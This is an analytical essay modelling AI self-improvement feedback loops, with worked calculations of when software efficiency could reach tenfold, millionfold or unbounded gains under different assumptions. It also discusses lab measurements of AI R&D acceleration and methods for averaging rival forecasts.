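A loop that is too weak to sustain itself can still make progress much faster. If *m* is the strength of the loop, with 1 as the threshold, and people and chips keep growing as before, then the idea production function implies that progress eventually settles at

pace with feedback = pace without feedback / (1 − m)

Progress is 1.25 times as fast as it would be without feedback when *m* is 0.2, twice as fast when *m* is 0.5, and ten times as fast when *m* is 0.9. In each case the pace rises for a while and then levels off. The formula stops giving a finite pace only when *m* reaches 1.

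### The case that the loop is far too weak

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction writer, argued in September 2026 that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. That puts *m* between 0.1 and 0.2 on the scale above, compared with about 0.6 from Cunningham and colleagues' figures. At Naam's values, feedback would eventually make progress only 11% to 25% faster.

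Part of Naam's case is that real research is harder for AI than benchmarks suggest. In OpenAI's records of its own research tasks, models working without human help finished 86% of those that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Their success rate fell to about 80% for tasks of around 15 minutes, and was no better in July than for the year so far. Naam estimates from benchmark scores that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's 2026 models, should have the same success rate on tasks 16 times as long, or about four hours. He accepts that the two sets of tasks differ but thinks the gap is too large for that to explain.

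He also argues, according to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, that research has diminishing returns, that faster progress will need exponentially more computing and money, and that AI progress shows no sign of accelerating. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas use spending data to reach a similar conclusion, that ideas in AI are probably getting harder to find. They accept that progress has sped up, but find that each unit of it costs more than the last.

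Diminishing returns alone do not show that the loop is weak, since chip research had them too and its returns were about 5. Lack of autonomy does not show it either, because a model that fails at long tasks can still speed up the people who use it, and an assistant that keeps improving is a form of feedback. OpenAI's records are better evidence that full automation is some way off than that the loop is weak. If it is some way off, growth models that assume full automation do not apply yet.

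The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel replies that AI research resembles mathematics, where persistence and many easy ideas can achieve a lot. In about three years, models went from unreliable addition to a claimed solution to a famous unsolved problem, and he expects their research ability to jump in the same way. His argument rests on an analogy, and AI research, unlike mathematics, needs experiments. Naam acknowledges that he could be wrong and that forecasters have often underestimated AI. Since he wrote, evidence against the claim that progress shows no acceleration has emerged from inside a laboratory.

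### What the laboratories measure

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude did this work under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to rate the tasks. Naam notes that Claude led or collaborated on more than 90% of tasks but completed none autonomously.

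It is hard to work out how much AI speeds up research from the rising share of tasks it can do. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps to pick apples. Several researchers have observed that such agents so far find only the easiest improvements. If people would soon have found the same improvements, the agent makes some gains arrive earlier but does little to make the hardest ones easier to reach.

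In September, Anthropic said its pace had not shown a sustained doubling. By November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The assessment followed 11 weeks of access to internal data and interviews with staff.

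*How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (The Indian Express) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval does not include uncertainty about the choice of method. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from other laboratories lowers the estimate to 1.4.

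METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. On that guess, if progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before, it would be about 1.2 times as fast without AI's help, so AI multiplies the pace by 1.6. In the formula for a weak loop, a long-run multiple of 1.6 corresponds to *m* of about 0.4, which is well above Naam's figure but below the threshold. The true strength could be higher, because the pace may still be rising towards its long-run level.

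The feedback could also be weaker than measured. METR is confident that faster growth in training computing did not cause the acceleration, but laboratories also use chips to run automated researchers and experiments. A company that buys more chips will get more help from AI even if its models stay the same, and that part of the speed-up is not feedback from better software. In *Iron Makes Iron*, a post on Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball of OpenAI mentions critics who think spending on computing explains Anthropic's progress.

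In informal polls, employees with access to Anthropic's most capable internal model gave much larger estimates, putting their productivity at around 12 times what it would be without AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR considers these answers very weak evidence, because employees answered with little thought and a faster employee doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor.

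### A higher speed or a rising one

METR's estimate compares one period with another and shows that progress became faster. An asymptote requires the speed to keep rising without more people or chips, which such a comparison cannot show. Suppose that efficiency is tripling each year. With *s* = 0.4, progress would be about 80% faster after one year, and the curve would go to infinity 15 months after that. A new coding tool that gave research a single, lasting 80% speedup would produce the same measurement at the end of the year, but steady exponential growth would follow.

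*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes the same distinction for successive generations of models. Its test is whether the effects of a small improvement grow or fade from one generation to the next. Progress can be rapid while the effects fade, and the effects can begin to grow before any acceleration is visible. Knowing that a laboratory's pace has doubled or stayed the same is therefore not enough to show whether the effects are growing or fading.

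A series of measurements would help, but Anthropic's numbers provide only an imperfect one. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the estimated speed-up rose from at least 1.5 times in September to 1.7 and then 1.9. The last increase came from adding unreleased models to the data, so it partly reflects more complete data for the same year. METR also warns that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case some of the speed-up is a return to normal. And the index covers tasks that are easy to check, on which models may be improving faster than at research as a whole.

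Other parts of METR's work point towards further acceleration. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress over the following 12 months, but it has little confidence in that conclusion because it changed its mind several times during the assessment. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold in July. Anthropic wrote in a filing for its stock market launch that it "may imminently meet" its definition of dramatic acceleration due to AI.

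Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defends the redactions. He agrees that AI is speeding up the company's research but finds it hard to say by how much, and he argues that publishing the causes of the speedup could help others go faster. Cunningham and colleagues ask laboratories for less sensitive numbers: how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing, how they split research spending among people, data and computing, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. The first two would narrow the range for λ/β, and the third would help replace the 9% with a measurement.

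## Why different assumptions can give similar dates

Estimates of the returns to research fall on both sides of 1, so nobody yet knows whether research would speed up or slow down once AI did all of it. Which of these happens has little effect on some predicted arrival dates but almost entirely determines others.

### One laboratory and three uses for its gains

Suppose AI does all the research in a laboratory with a fixed number of chips, and that λ = 0.6 and β = 0.8. Software efficiency, *A*, is growing at a continuous rate of 100% a year. If that rate stayed constant, *A* would double every 8.3 months.

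When its software becomes more efficient, the laboratory can run more researchers, faster researchers or some of each. The growth rate is proportional to v L^λ A^(−β), where *L* is the number of researchers and *v* is their speed. Each choice therefore gives a different acceleration exponent:

copies only (L rises in proportion to A): s = λ − β = 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2

half to each (L and v both rise as A^0.5): s = 0.5λ + 0.5 − β = 0.3 + 0.5 − 0.8 = 0

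speed only (v rises in proportion to A): s = 1 − β = 1 − 0.8 = 0.2

"Half to each" means an equal split in logarithms. When *A* doubles, the laboratory runs 1.41 times as many researchers, each 1.41 times as fast, and the two factors multiply to 2.

Adding up the time that each small gain takes gives the wait until *A* has grown *G*-fold:

years to a G-fold gain = (1 − G^(−s)) / (s × present growth rate)

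If *s* is zero, growth is exponential and the wait is the natural logarithm of *G* divided by the growth rate.

| Gain in *A* | Copies only (s = −0.2) | Half to each (s = 0) | Speed only (s = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | 2.9 years | 2.3 years | 1.8 years |
| Thousandfold | 14.9 years | 6.9 years | 3.7 years |
| Millionfold | 74 years | 13.8 years | 4.7 years |
| Infinity | never | never | 5 years |

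Progress slows down with copies, stays exponential with an equal split, and explodes with speed, which is the only case with an asymptote. Yet *A* first doubles after about 8 or 9 months in all three cases, and the tenfold gains come within 13 months of one another. A thousandfold gain takes four times as long with copies as with speed, and a millionfold gain takes 16 times as long.

For modest gains, the gap between two models' dates is roughly half the difference in *s* times the square of the logarithm of the gain, so twice as many doublings produce about four times the gap. The gap between copies and speed is 1.1 years for a tenfold gain and 4.6 years for a hundredfold gain. The choice between them therefore matters little for predicting when software will be ten times as efficient, but it does matter for predicting a millionfold gain.

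The 74-year figure in the table also depends on the shape of the equation. Ord points out that diminishing returns in a power law can slow growth but never stop it, which he regards as a by-product of the equation's simple form. If software had a ceiling at a hundred thousand times its present efficiency, it could never improve a millionfold, but the dates for a tenfold gain would hardly change.

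### Slower fishing-out

If ideas run out more slowly, with β = 0.4 instead of 0.8, every *s* rises by 0.4 and all three cases have an asymptote.

| Gain in *A* | Copies only (s = 0.2) | Half to each (s = 0.4) | Speed only (s = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | 1.8 years | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| Thousandfold | 3.7 years | 2.3 years | 1.6 years |
| Millionfold | 4.7 years | 2.5 years | 1.7 years |
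| Infinity | 5 years | 2.5 years | 1.7 years |

Even the asymptote dates are now within about three years of one another, but the longest wait is still three times the shortest. Whether the dates count as similar therefore depends on what the forecast is for. A government that needs ten years to prepare would be too late in every case, while a company planning its next two years would care a great deal which date was right.

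The difference in *s* between copies and speed is 1 − λ, which is 0.4 here, for any value of β. But the date of the asymptote depends on 1/*s*, so the same difference in *s* changes the date far more when *s* is small.

| β | Asymptote with copies only | Asymptote with speed only | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7 years | 1 year | 8 months |
| 0.4 | 5 years | 1.7 years | 3.3 years |
| 0.5 | 10 years | 2 years | 8 years |
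| 0.59 | 100 years | 2.4 years | 98 years |
| 0.8 | never | 5 years | no finite gap |

The models therefore give similar asymptote dates when *s* is well above zero in all of them, but the dates move far apart as *s* approaches zero in any one model. A weaker parallel penalty also brings the dates closer together. With λ = 0.9 and β = 0.4, the dates for copies and speed are only four months apart, because extra researchers are then almost as useful as faster ones.

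When *s* is close to zero, models can give nearly the same date for a finite threshold but very different asymptotes. At a starting rate of 100% a year, *s* = 0.001 and *s* = −0.001 both give a thousandfold gain after about 6.9 years, with the two dates about two and a half weeks apart. Yet the asymptote is a thousand years away if *s* = 0.001, and there is none if *s* = −0.001. Ord warns that long-run behaviour near such a borderline is extremely sensitive to small differences, while the measurements of AI ability that could reveal those differences are rough and noisy.

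Published estimates can give very different dates even when they all imply acceleration. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of λ/β from 1.2 to 1.9 across three areas of AI research. If β is 1.01 and software starts out growing at 15.4% a month, as in the calculation by Li and colleagues, a ratio of 1.2 puts a tenfold gain 12 months away and the asymptote 32 months away. A ratio of 1.9 puts them 6 and 7 months away.

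### A shared starting rate

The simplest reason different models give similar dates is that modellers fit them to the same present growth rate. At a constant 100% a year, a tenfold gain takes 2.3 years, and in the first table the choice between copies and speed changes that time by only about half a year either way. *A* reaches a nearby threshold before the exponent has much effect.

A hyperbolic model by Ege Erdil shows how much of the agreement depends on this shared rate. In Metaculus' *Hyperbolic takeoff*, an entry in an essay contest run by the forecasting site, he measures AI's yearly output, *x*, and the yearly spending on improving AI, *f*, as shares of the present world economy. While people do the research, the speed of progress is

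dx/dt = k f^(1+s)

where *k* is a constant. Once AI can replace people, its own output adds to the resources for improving it:

dx/dt = k (x + f)^(1+s)

Erdil takes *s* to be about 0.5, from David Roodman's fit to the history of world output, and checks that value against past growth. If the economy was growing by 0.1% a year around AD 1, hyperbolic growth would reach a singularity 1,000/*s* years later. An *s* above 1 would put the singularity before the year 1000, whereas 0.5 puts it around 2000. Allowing for some luck, 0.5 is roughly the largest value consistent with history.

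To find *k*, he uses figures for 2021, when AI earned about $50 billion in revenue and attracted about $100 billion in investment. He expected revenue to rise to $60 billion the next year. On these figures, spending 0.1% of world output raised AI's output by 0.01% of world output, which makes *k* about 3. If AI that could replace people arrived today and the whole world economy went into improving it, *x* would start at 1, growing at 300% a year. The asymptote would be 1/(0.5 × 3) years away, or eight months. World output would first double after about 70 days.

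Erdil gets the 300% growth rate by extrapolating a power law from spending of 0.1% of world output to spending of 100%, so *s* affects the starting rate as well as the acceleration. The table compares the results when the 300% is held constant with the results when *k* is refitted to the 2021 figures for each *s*.

| *s* | Asymptote if growth starts at 300% a year | Asymptote if *k* is refitted |
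|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 10 months | 19 months |
| 0.5 | 8 months | 8 months |
| 0.6 | 7 months | 3 months |

Erdil's uncertainty about *s* is about 0.1 either way. That range hardly changes the date if the starting rate is the same for every value of *s*, but otherwise it moves the date from three months away to more than a year and a half away.

The date is even more sensitive to the investment figure. If the same rise in revenue had needed only $10 billion of investment, *k* would be 100 and the asymptote would be a week away.

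When forecasts share a growth rate, their agreement is weak evidence that the date is right. If the laboratory in the worked example is actually growing at 50% a year, the time to every date in its tables doubles, and the three cases still agree just as well. Three forecasters who take their growth rate from one report are relying on the same measurement, even if their theories are very different.

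Reading a single phrase in that report differently can move all their dates together. With *s* = 0.39, the two readings of "doubles every 4.5 months" described earlier put the asymptote about 17 or 19 months away. Li and colleagues mention a third reading, in which *A* would grow by its present amount in 4.5 months at its current rate of increase. This puts the asymptote 11.5 months away.

The models also often have a similar mathematical form. Sandberg finds it unsurprising that so many of them lead to rapid or infinite growth, because a quantity that contributes to its own growth in proportion to its size already grows exponentially, and any further increasing returns make it grow faster than that. He adds that people who expect a singularity are more likely to fit models that can produce one. Agreement among a dozen such models may therefore be better evidence of modellers' habits than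 of what will happen.

Models that share a power law also leave out cases like Ord's logarithm, where growth accelerates forever without an asymptote. Another of Ord's examples is a measure whose monthly growth rate starts at 10% and rises by ten percentage points every month.

### A slow start and a fast finish

Under hyperbolic growth, most of the wait for a singularity is over before growth becomes extreme. The reciprocal of the growth rate falls in a straight line to zero, so for any positive *s* the growth rate has increased tenfold when 90% of the wait is over, and a hundredfold when 99% is over. People who disagree about how extreme growth must be to count as a singularity will therefore all choose dates in the last tenth of the wait, provided they require at least a tenfold increase in the growth rate.

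Chan and colleagues estimate that AI progress would become ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half of full automation, if returns stayed at their historical levels and no other bottleneck appeared. In Li and colleagues' reconstruction of this calculation, the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes about 76% as long as the one before. Nine doublings take 17.3 months, and infinitely many would take 19. The first three doublings take more than half of those 19 months.

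The choice of threshold therefore matters little when *s* is large. In the worked example, the thousandfold gain comes ten days before the asymptote when *s* = 0.6, but 15 months before it when *s* = 0.2.

The slow start also makes the date sensitive to luck. Li and colleagues replace smooth progress with separate improvements that arrive at random, more often as *A* rises. If each one doubles *A* and the first takes 4.5 months on average, the average wait for the asymptote is 19 months. Even when λ, β and the starting rate are known exactly, there is a 5% chance that the wait is less than 10 months and a 5% chance that it is more than 32. One late improvement at the beginning can cause a long delay. If each improvement adds only 5% to *A*, the random variations average out better, and the typical error falls from 37% of the wait to about 10%.

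Two models whose dates differ by a few months may therefore be impossible to tell apart from the outcome, and telling them apart earlier is not much easier. Li and colleagues derive how many improvements an observer must see to distinguish accelerating arrivals from steady ones. Their formula applies to small increases in the arrival rate, but applying it roughly to doublings with *s* = 0.39 gives about eight improvements at a 5% error rate. By then almost 17 of the 19 months have passed. The calculation also assumes that the observer sees every improvement and knows the starting rate and the size of the possible acceleration, which is more than anyone knows about a real laboratory.

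Uncertainty about *s* near zero can make the average time to the asymptote infinite. Suppose that growth starts at 100% a year and that *s* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.4. There is a 50% chance of reaching the asymptote within five years, a 10% chance that it takes more than 25 years and a 1% chance that it takes more than 250. Very long waits are unlikely, but they are long enough to make the average infinite, even though every possible value of *s* above zero gives a finite date. Li and colleagues prove a similar result for their random model.

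### Inputs that multiply every year

Forecasters often disagree by orders of magnitude about what AI needs, such as how much computing it takes to train a system that can do research. If the supply of that input is growing exponentially, a large disagreement about the requirement becomes a much smaller one about the date:

delay = log(disagreement) / log(yearly growth factor)

| Yearly growth of the input | Delay from a tenfold disagreement | Delay from a thousandfold disagreement |
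|---|---|---|
| 15 times | 0.85 years | 2.5 years |
| 5 times | 1.4 years | 4.3 years |
| 2 times | 3.3 years | 10 years |
| 1.4 times | 6.8 years | 21 years |

With computing power growing fivefold a year, a forecaster who thinks AI will need ten times as much of it as another forecaster estimates should predict a date less than a year and a half later. So their dates can be similar even if both estimates are wrong.

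In Solomonoff's model, large disagreements about assumptions also lead to smaller disagreements about dates. Cutting yearly spending on artificial scientists to a hundredth makes the time until the model reaches infinity less than five times as long.

Fast growth keeps the dates close together only while it lasts. Computing grows this quickly because companies buy more chips every year, and they cannot multiply their spending indefinitely. If growth slows from fivefold a year to 1.4-fold, about the pace of Moore's Law, the delay from a tenfold disagreement rises from 1.4 years to almost seven. Slower growth widens every gap in the same proportion, so forecasts that are close together during a boom can move far apart when it ends.

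A slowdown in computing growth also delays the date more when the estimated requirement is higher. Suppose one forecaster thinks AI needs ten times today's computing and another thinks it needs ten thousand times. If computing grows fivefold a year, their dates are 1.4 and 5.7 years away. If growth drops after two years to 1.4-fold a year, the lower requirement has already been met, but the higher one won't be met until almost 20 years from today.

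### The wait before automation

Most growth models of AI measure time from when AI takes over the research, and the wait until then may be longer than everything that follows. If the laboratory in the β = 0.4 example reaches full automation in ten years, its asymptote dates become 15, 12.5 and 11.7 years from now. The dates differed threefold when measured from automation and now differ by less than a third, but the gap in years is the same. A long wait makes the dates look more alike without resolving the disagreement about what happens afterwards.

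The trajectory that Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has described has this structure. With people alone doing the work, he expected software efficiency to double about once a year, depending on investment. By the time AI did most of the work, he expected progress to be perhaps twice as fast, so that efficiency doubled every six months. From there he expected roughly hyperbolic growth. He uses "hyperbolic" for any curve that rises as a power of 1/(years left), which allows any positive *s*. The dates after AI takes over most of the work therefore depend on which *s* a reader supplies:

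| *s* | Tenfold gain | Thousandfold gain | Infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 16 months | 32 months | 43 months |
| 0.5 | 12 months | 17 months | 17 months |
| 1 | 8 months | 9 months | 9 months |

Without acceleration, a doubling every six months would give a tenfold gain after 20 months. So all four tenfold dates are within a year of one another. Christiano's starting point now looks slow, since software efficiency that triples every year already doubles in less than eight months.

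With *s* = 0.5, Christiano's starting rate gives 17 months and Erdil's gives eight. The two models describe different quantities, software efficiency and the economic output of AI, and were fitted to different evidence, so the similarity is partly luck. It is also little help in predicting the calendar year. Erdil's figure assumes that the whole world economy goes into improving AI, but Metaculus' essay argues that more than 10–20% would be impractical because prices for chips and other inputs would rise sharply. The eight-month figure would then apply only after the economy had doubled two or three times, perhaps between 2060 and 2080.

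Erdil concludes that the later AI arrives, the faster the takeoff should be, because a richer world can put more resources into AI. In his simulation, half of the takeoffs last between one month and one year, with a median of three months. When he uses the Metaculus community's forecast of the arrival date instead of his own assumptions about the size of the economy, the range becomes four months to three years, with a median of one year.

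A shorter runaway does little to make up for a later start. With *s* = 0.5, the economy has to quadruple before the runaway takes half as long. Quadrupling takes 46 years at 3% growth a year, and it shortens an eight-month runaway by four months. Forecasters who disagree by decades about when AI can do the research will therefore disagree by decades about the date of the singularity, even if they accept every other part of the model.

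For forecasters who expect automation soon, the runaway is a substantial part of the total time. Chan and colleagues, writing in September 2026, mention tentative extrapolations in which AI automates months-long research projects by mid-2028. That is less than two years after their paper, about as long as the year and a half they estimate for a tenfold faster pace. Full automation could come later, but on a short timeline the value of *s* matters about as much as the date the feedback begins.

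The transition between the two periods may also be gradual. Erdil's model of this raises AI's contribution to the power ρ(1 + *s*), where ρ rises from 0 to 1 as AI takes over more of the work. Growth becomes hyperbolic once ρ(1 + *s*) passes 1. With *s* = 0.5, this happens at ρ = 2/3, before AI can replace people completely. For a wide range of settings, AI that could replace people then arrives one or two years, instead of eight months, before the singularity.

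### When a bottleneck removes the runaway

The reasons for agreement about an asymptote apply only if there is one. Suppose the laboratory with β = 0.8 puts all its gains into speed, but slow experiments keep its growth rate from exceeding three times the starting value. It reaches that limit after 3.3 years, when *A* has grown 243-fold, and then continues at a steady 300% a year, so it has no asymptote.

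| Gain in *A* | No limit | Growth limited to 3 times its starting rate | Growth limited to 1.2 times its starting rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | 1.8 years | 1.8 years | 2.0 years |
| Thousandfold | 3.7 years | 3.8 years | 5.8 years |
| Millionfold | 4.7 years | 6.1 years | 11.6 years |
| Infinity | 5 years | never | never |

Any limit on growth removes the asymptote, but a limit that takes effect late delays the thousandfold gain by only three weeks. If the growth rate can rise by only a fifth, the thousandfold gain comes two years later and growth stays close to an ordinary exponential. How early a bottleneck takes effect therefore affects most dates more than whether one exists.

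Training time is a plausible bottleneck of this kind. Chan and colleagues report that training runs can take three months or more, although developers can also improve an existing model repeatedly without retraining it from scratch. A fixed delay between making an improvement and using it rules out an asymptote, as Ord's minimum generation time does, but Li and colleagues show that growth can still be fast if λ/β is above 1. In the long run, the number of doublings so far is multiplied by λ/β during each delay. With λ/β = 1.39 and a delay of three months, that number would rise by 39% every three months.

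A bottleneck can also weaken the feedback itself. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, growth accelerates only if the weaker of the returns to efficiency and capability exceeds 1. The excess over 1 determines how quickly it accelerates. With returns of 1.39, for example, each 1% increase in cumulative research raises the growth rate by 0.39%. For progress to become ten times as fast, cumulative research has to grow about sevenfold with returns of 2.21, almost 400-fold with returns of 1.39, and about 200-trillion-fold with returns of 1.07. In the last case, software would probably reach some limit long before progress became that fast.

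## Averaging over extreme hypotheses

A forecaster who can't tell whether a laboratory will use its gains for more copies or for more speed might average the two cases. In the laboratory that starts at 100% growth a year with β = 0.8, using the gains for speed gives *s* = 0.2 and a millionfold gain after 4.7 years, while using them for copies gives *s* = −0.2 and a millionfold gain after 74 years. The forecaster can average these cases in several ways, and the results differ by decades. The right method depends on what the forecaster believes about the two extremes.

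### Two beliefs behind an average

Some people average because they think the truth lies between the extremes. Their argument runs:

1. There is one true value of *s*, and each model's value is an estimate of it.
2. The estimates are as likely to be too high as too low, and their errors are at least partly independent.
3. Errors of this kind partly cancel out in an average.

The forecaster should then put the average value into a single model, called a *blend*. A blend also makes sense if the extremes are simplified versions of a process that includes both, such as a laboratory that splits its gains between more copies and higher speed.

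Other people think that one extreme is true and they don't know which:

1. The models describe rival mechanisms, and only one of them operates.
2. The evidence does not settle which one.
3. Whichever it is, the world will follow that model's curve all the way.

This forecaster should work out each model's dates separately and give each model a probability. The result is a *mixture*.

Economists face the same choice when they combine expert opinions. *Gamma Discounting and the Combination of Forecasts* (Freeman and Groom, 2010) contrasts treating experts as either right or wrong with treating them all as wrong to varying degrees. Adding experts can reduce the uncertainty only under the second treatment.

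Suppose 100 forecasters estimate *s*, and half say 0.2 and half say −0.2. If their estimates are independent errors around one true value, the average is 0 with a standard error of 0.02, and the millionfold gain probably comes after 11 to 18 years. If the forecasters are instead backing rival mechanisms, the gain comes after either 4.7 years or 74 years, and asking more forecasters doesn't narrow that down. A split like this, with nobody near zero, would suggest rival mechanisms, because independent errors usually cluster around the true value.

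### Three answers to one question

If a forecaster thinks *s* = 0.2 and *s* = −0.2 are equally likely, a millionfold gain has a 50% chance of taking 4.7 years and a 50% chance of taking 74. Averaging these two times gives 39.5 years. Averaging the exponents instead gives *s* = 0, for which the gain takes 13.8 years.

| Chance of a millionfold gain by | Averaged exponents | Averaged dates | Mixture |
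|---|---|---|---|
| Year 10 | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Year 20 | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Year 50 | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Year 100 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If one of the extreme hypotheses is true, a government that prepares for year 14 will be nine years late under the fast model or sixty years early under the slow one. The 39.5 years is a correct average of the waiting times, but nothing special happens around then under either model. The median is no better as a summary, because it jumps from 74 years to 4.7 when the weight on the fast model rises from 49% to 51%.

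For a tenfold gain the choice hardly matters, because the two models' dates are close together.

For the asymptote, one of the three answers doesn't exist, because "five years" and "never" have no average. The blended curve has *s* = 0 and therefore no asymptote, which turns an even chance of one into no chance. The mixture keeps the 50% chance of an asymptote in year five.

### Averaging levels instead of dates

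A forecaster could also ask how advanced technology will be by a given date. After four years, efficiency has grown 3,125-fold on the fast curve and 19-fold on the slow one. The mean of the two is about 1,570, while the blend with *s* = 0 gives 55 and averaging the logarithms gives 243.

The mean is almost exactly half of the fast curve's level because the slow curve adds very little. As year five approaches, both the mean and the fast curve go to infinity. The mean would do so even if the forecaster gave the fast model only a 1% chance, although efficiency would then be 99% likely to have grown just 32-fold by year five. A chart of expected efficiency therefore has an asymptote whenever any model in the mixture has one, however small that model's weight.

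The environmental economist Martin Weitzman found a similar effect in work on interest rates. Economists use a discount rate to convert future money into its value today. Suppose the right rate for the next century is equally likely to be 1% or 7%. A million pounds of climate damage in 100 years is worth either £368,000 or £900 today, and the average is £184,000. Discounting at the average rate of 4% gives only £18,000.

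Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, argued that the forecaster should average the present values rather than the discount rates. The £184,000 corresponds to a single rate of 1.7%. With the same two possible rates, the effective rate is 4.0% for payments one year away, 2.8% for 30 years and 1.2% for 400 years. It falls towards the lowest possible rate because the high-rate scenario adds less and less to the average as payments get further away.

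When values shrink, the case with the lowest rate of decline comes to dominate the average, just as the fastest-growing case does when values rise. If all the cases grow exponentially, this happens gradually, but a hyperbolic case dominates the average completely by a fixed date.

Weitzman averaged values today, but averaging future values gives a different answer for the same two rates. After a century, one pound invested today becomes £2.72 at 1% or £1,097 at 7%. The mean is about £550, which corresponds to a rate of 6.3%, close to the higher rate. Gollier (2009), in *Should we Discount the Far-Distant Future at its Lowest Possible Rate?*, called the assumption behind Weitzman's calculation arbitrary. Gollier and Weitzman (2010) then settled the puzzle in *How should the distant future be discounted when discount rates are uncertain?*, concluding that the long-run rate does fall towards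 its lowest possible value once people plan their spending optimally.

How to summarize a growth forecast depends on what people will use it for. An investor whose profits rise in proportion to *A* has reason to care about the mean level of *A*. A government deciding when to act needs the probability of each arrival date, and the mean level would mislead it.

The choice between a blend and a mixture has also made a measurable difference in climate economics. Weitzman asked more than 2,000 economists which discount rate to use for climate projects, and their answers ranged from −3% to 27%. Freeman and Groom (2014) point out in *Positively gamma discounting* that the question was ambiguous. Some economists may have given ethical views about future generations, and collecting more answers cannot reconcile those views. Others may have been forecasting interest rates, in which case each answer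 adds information.

Nobody had asked the economists whether their answers were ethical judgments or forecasts. If they were ethical judgments, the discount rate for payments 400 years away is 32% of the short-term rate. If they were forecasts, it is 72%, even if the economists' errors were so similar that all their answers held no more information than 12 independent ones. Treating the answers as ethical judgments triples the estimated damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide.

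### When the extremes bound the answer

The inference from "the truth lies between the extremes" to "the date does too" depends on the date moving in one direction as the assumption varies from one extreme to the other. Varying *s* itself meets this condition, because a higher *s* always brings the date forward. Any *s* between −0.2 and 0.2 therefore puts the millionfold gain between 4.7 and 74 years away.

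The condition can fail when research needs two complementary ingredients. Suppose λ = 0.6, β = 0.4 and growth again starts at 100% a year. One forecaster thinks only the number of researchers matters and so assumes the laboratory puts all its gains into number, which gives *s* = 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Another thinks only their quality matters, assumes all the gains go into quality, and gets the same result.

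In fact the laboratory needs both number and quality, and the scarcer one limits its research. It splits its gains evenly between them, so when *A* doubles, each rises by a factor of 1.41. Effective research also rises by only 1.41, and *s* is 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.4 = −0.1.

| What research needs | *s* | Thousandfold gain | Millionfold gain | Infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number only | 0.2 | 3.7 years | 4.7 years | 5 years |
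| Quality only | 0.2 | 3.7 years | 4.7 years | 5 years |
| Both | −0.1 | 10 years | 30 years | never |

The two forecasters agree on every date, and the true dates are all later. Averaging their views would not correct the error, because any blend or mixture of two identical forecasts is the same forecast. The model in which research needs both number and quality therefore has to be included as a separate hypothesis. If number and quality were substitutes, the two factors of 1.41 would multiply to 2, *s* would be 0.2, and the two extreme hypotheses would give the right dates.

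Actual progress can also be faster than either extreme predicts, for example if software and hardware research produce explosive growth together but not separately. A forecaster can check for both problems by working out a few intermediate cases before treating the extremes as bounds.

### Where the weights come from

A mixture needs a probability for each model. The standard way to set and revise these is Bayesian model averaging. The forecaster starts with a prior weight for each model, then multiplies it by the probability that the model gave to what has since happened:

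new weight = prior weight × probability of the data under the model / total for all models

The forecast is the average of the models' probabilities, using the new weights.

The data help more when the models' predictions are further apart. Suppose the two laboratory models start with equal weight, the fast one is true, and measurements of efficiency have a typical error of 30%. After one year the curves have risen 3.1-fold and 2.5-fold, and a measurement exactly on the fast curve raises that model's weight only from 50% to 56%. After two years, with only three years left before the asymptote, the curves have risen 13-fold and 5.4-fold, and a measurement on the fast curve raises its weight to about 99%.

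Data from before AI does all the research may not help a forecaster decide how much weight to give each model. If two models differ only in what happens after full automation, they assign the same probability to everything observed so far, so the forecaster's initial weights don't change.

A 2021 report by Tom Davidson, published by the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, gives a worked example. It estimates when AI will be able to do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person at no greater cost, which it calls AGI. Davidson imagines someone who has been isolated since the field began in 1956. Each year this person learns only how much research and computing went into AI, and that nobody has built AGI yet.

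The simplest rule treats each year as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success. If the chance in the first year was 1/*X*, then after *n* failures a standard version of the rule gives

chance in the next year = 1 / (X + n)

Laplace's rule of succession, a classic formula for such problems, has *X* = 2. Davidson rejects it because it implies a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research, and prefers a first-year chance between 1/1,000 and 1/100. The table shows how well each starting point predicted the 64 years without AGI up to 2020.

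| First-year chance | Probability of 64 failures | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1.5% | 20% |
| 1/100 | 61% | 9% |
| 1/300 | 82% | 4% |
| 1/1,000 | 94% | 1% |

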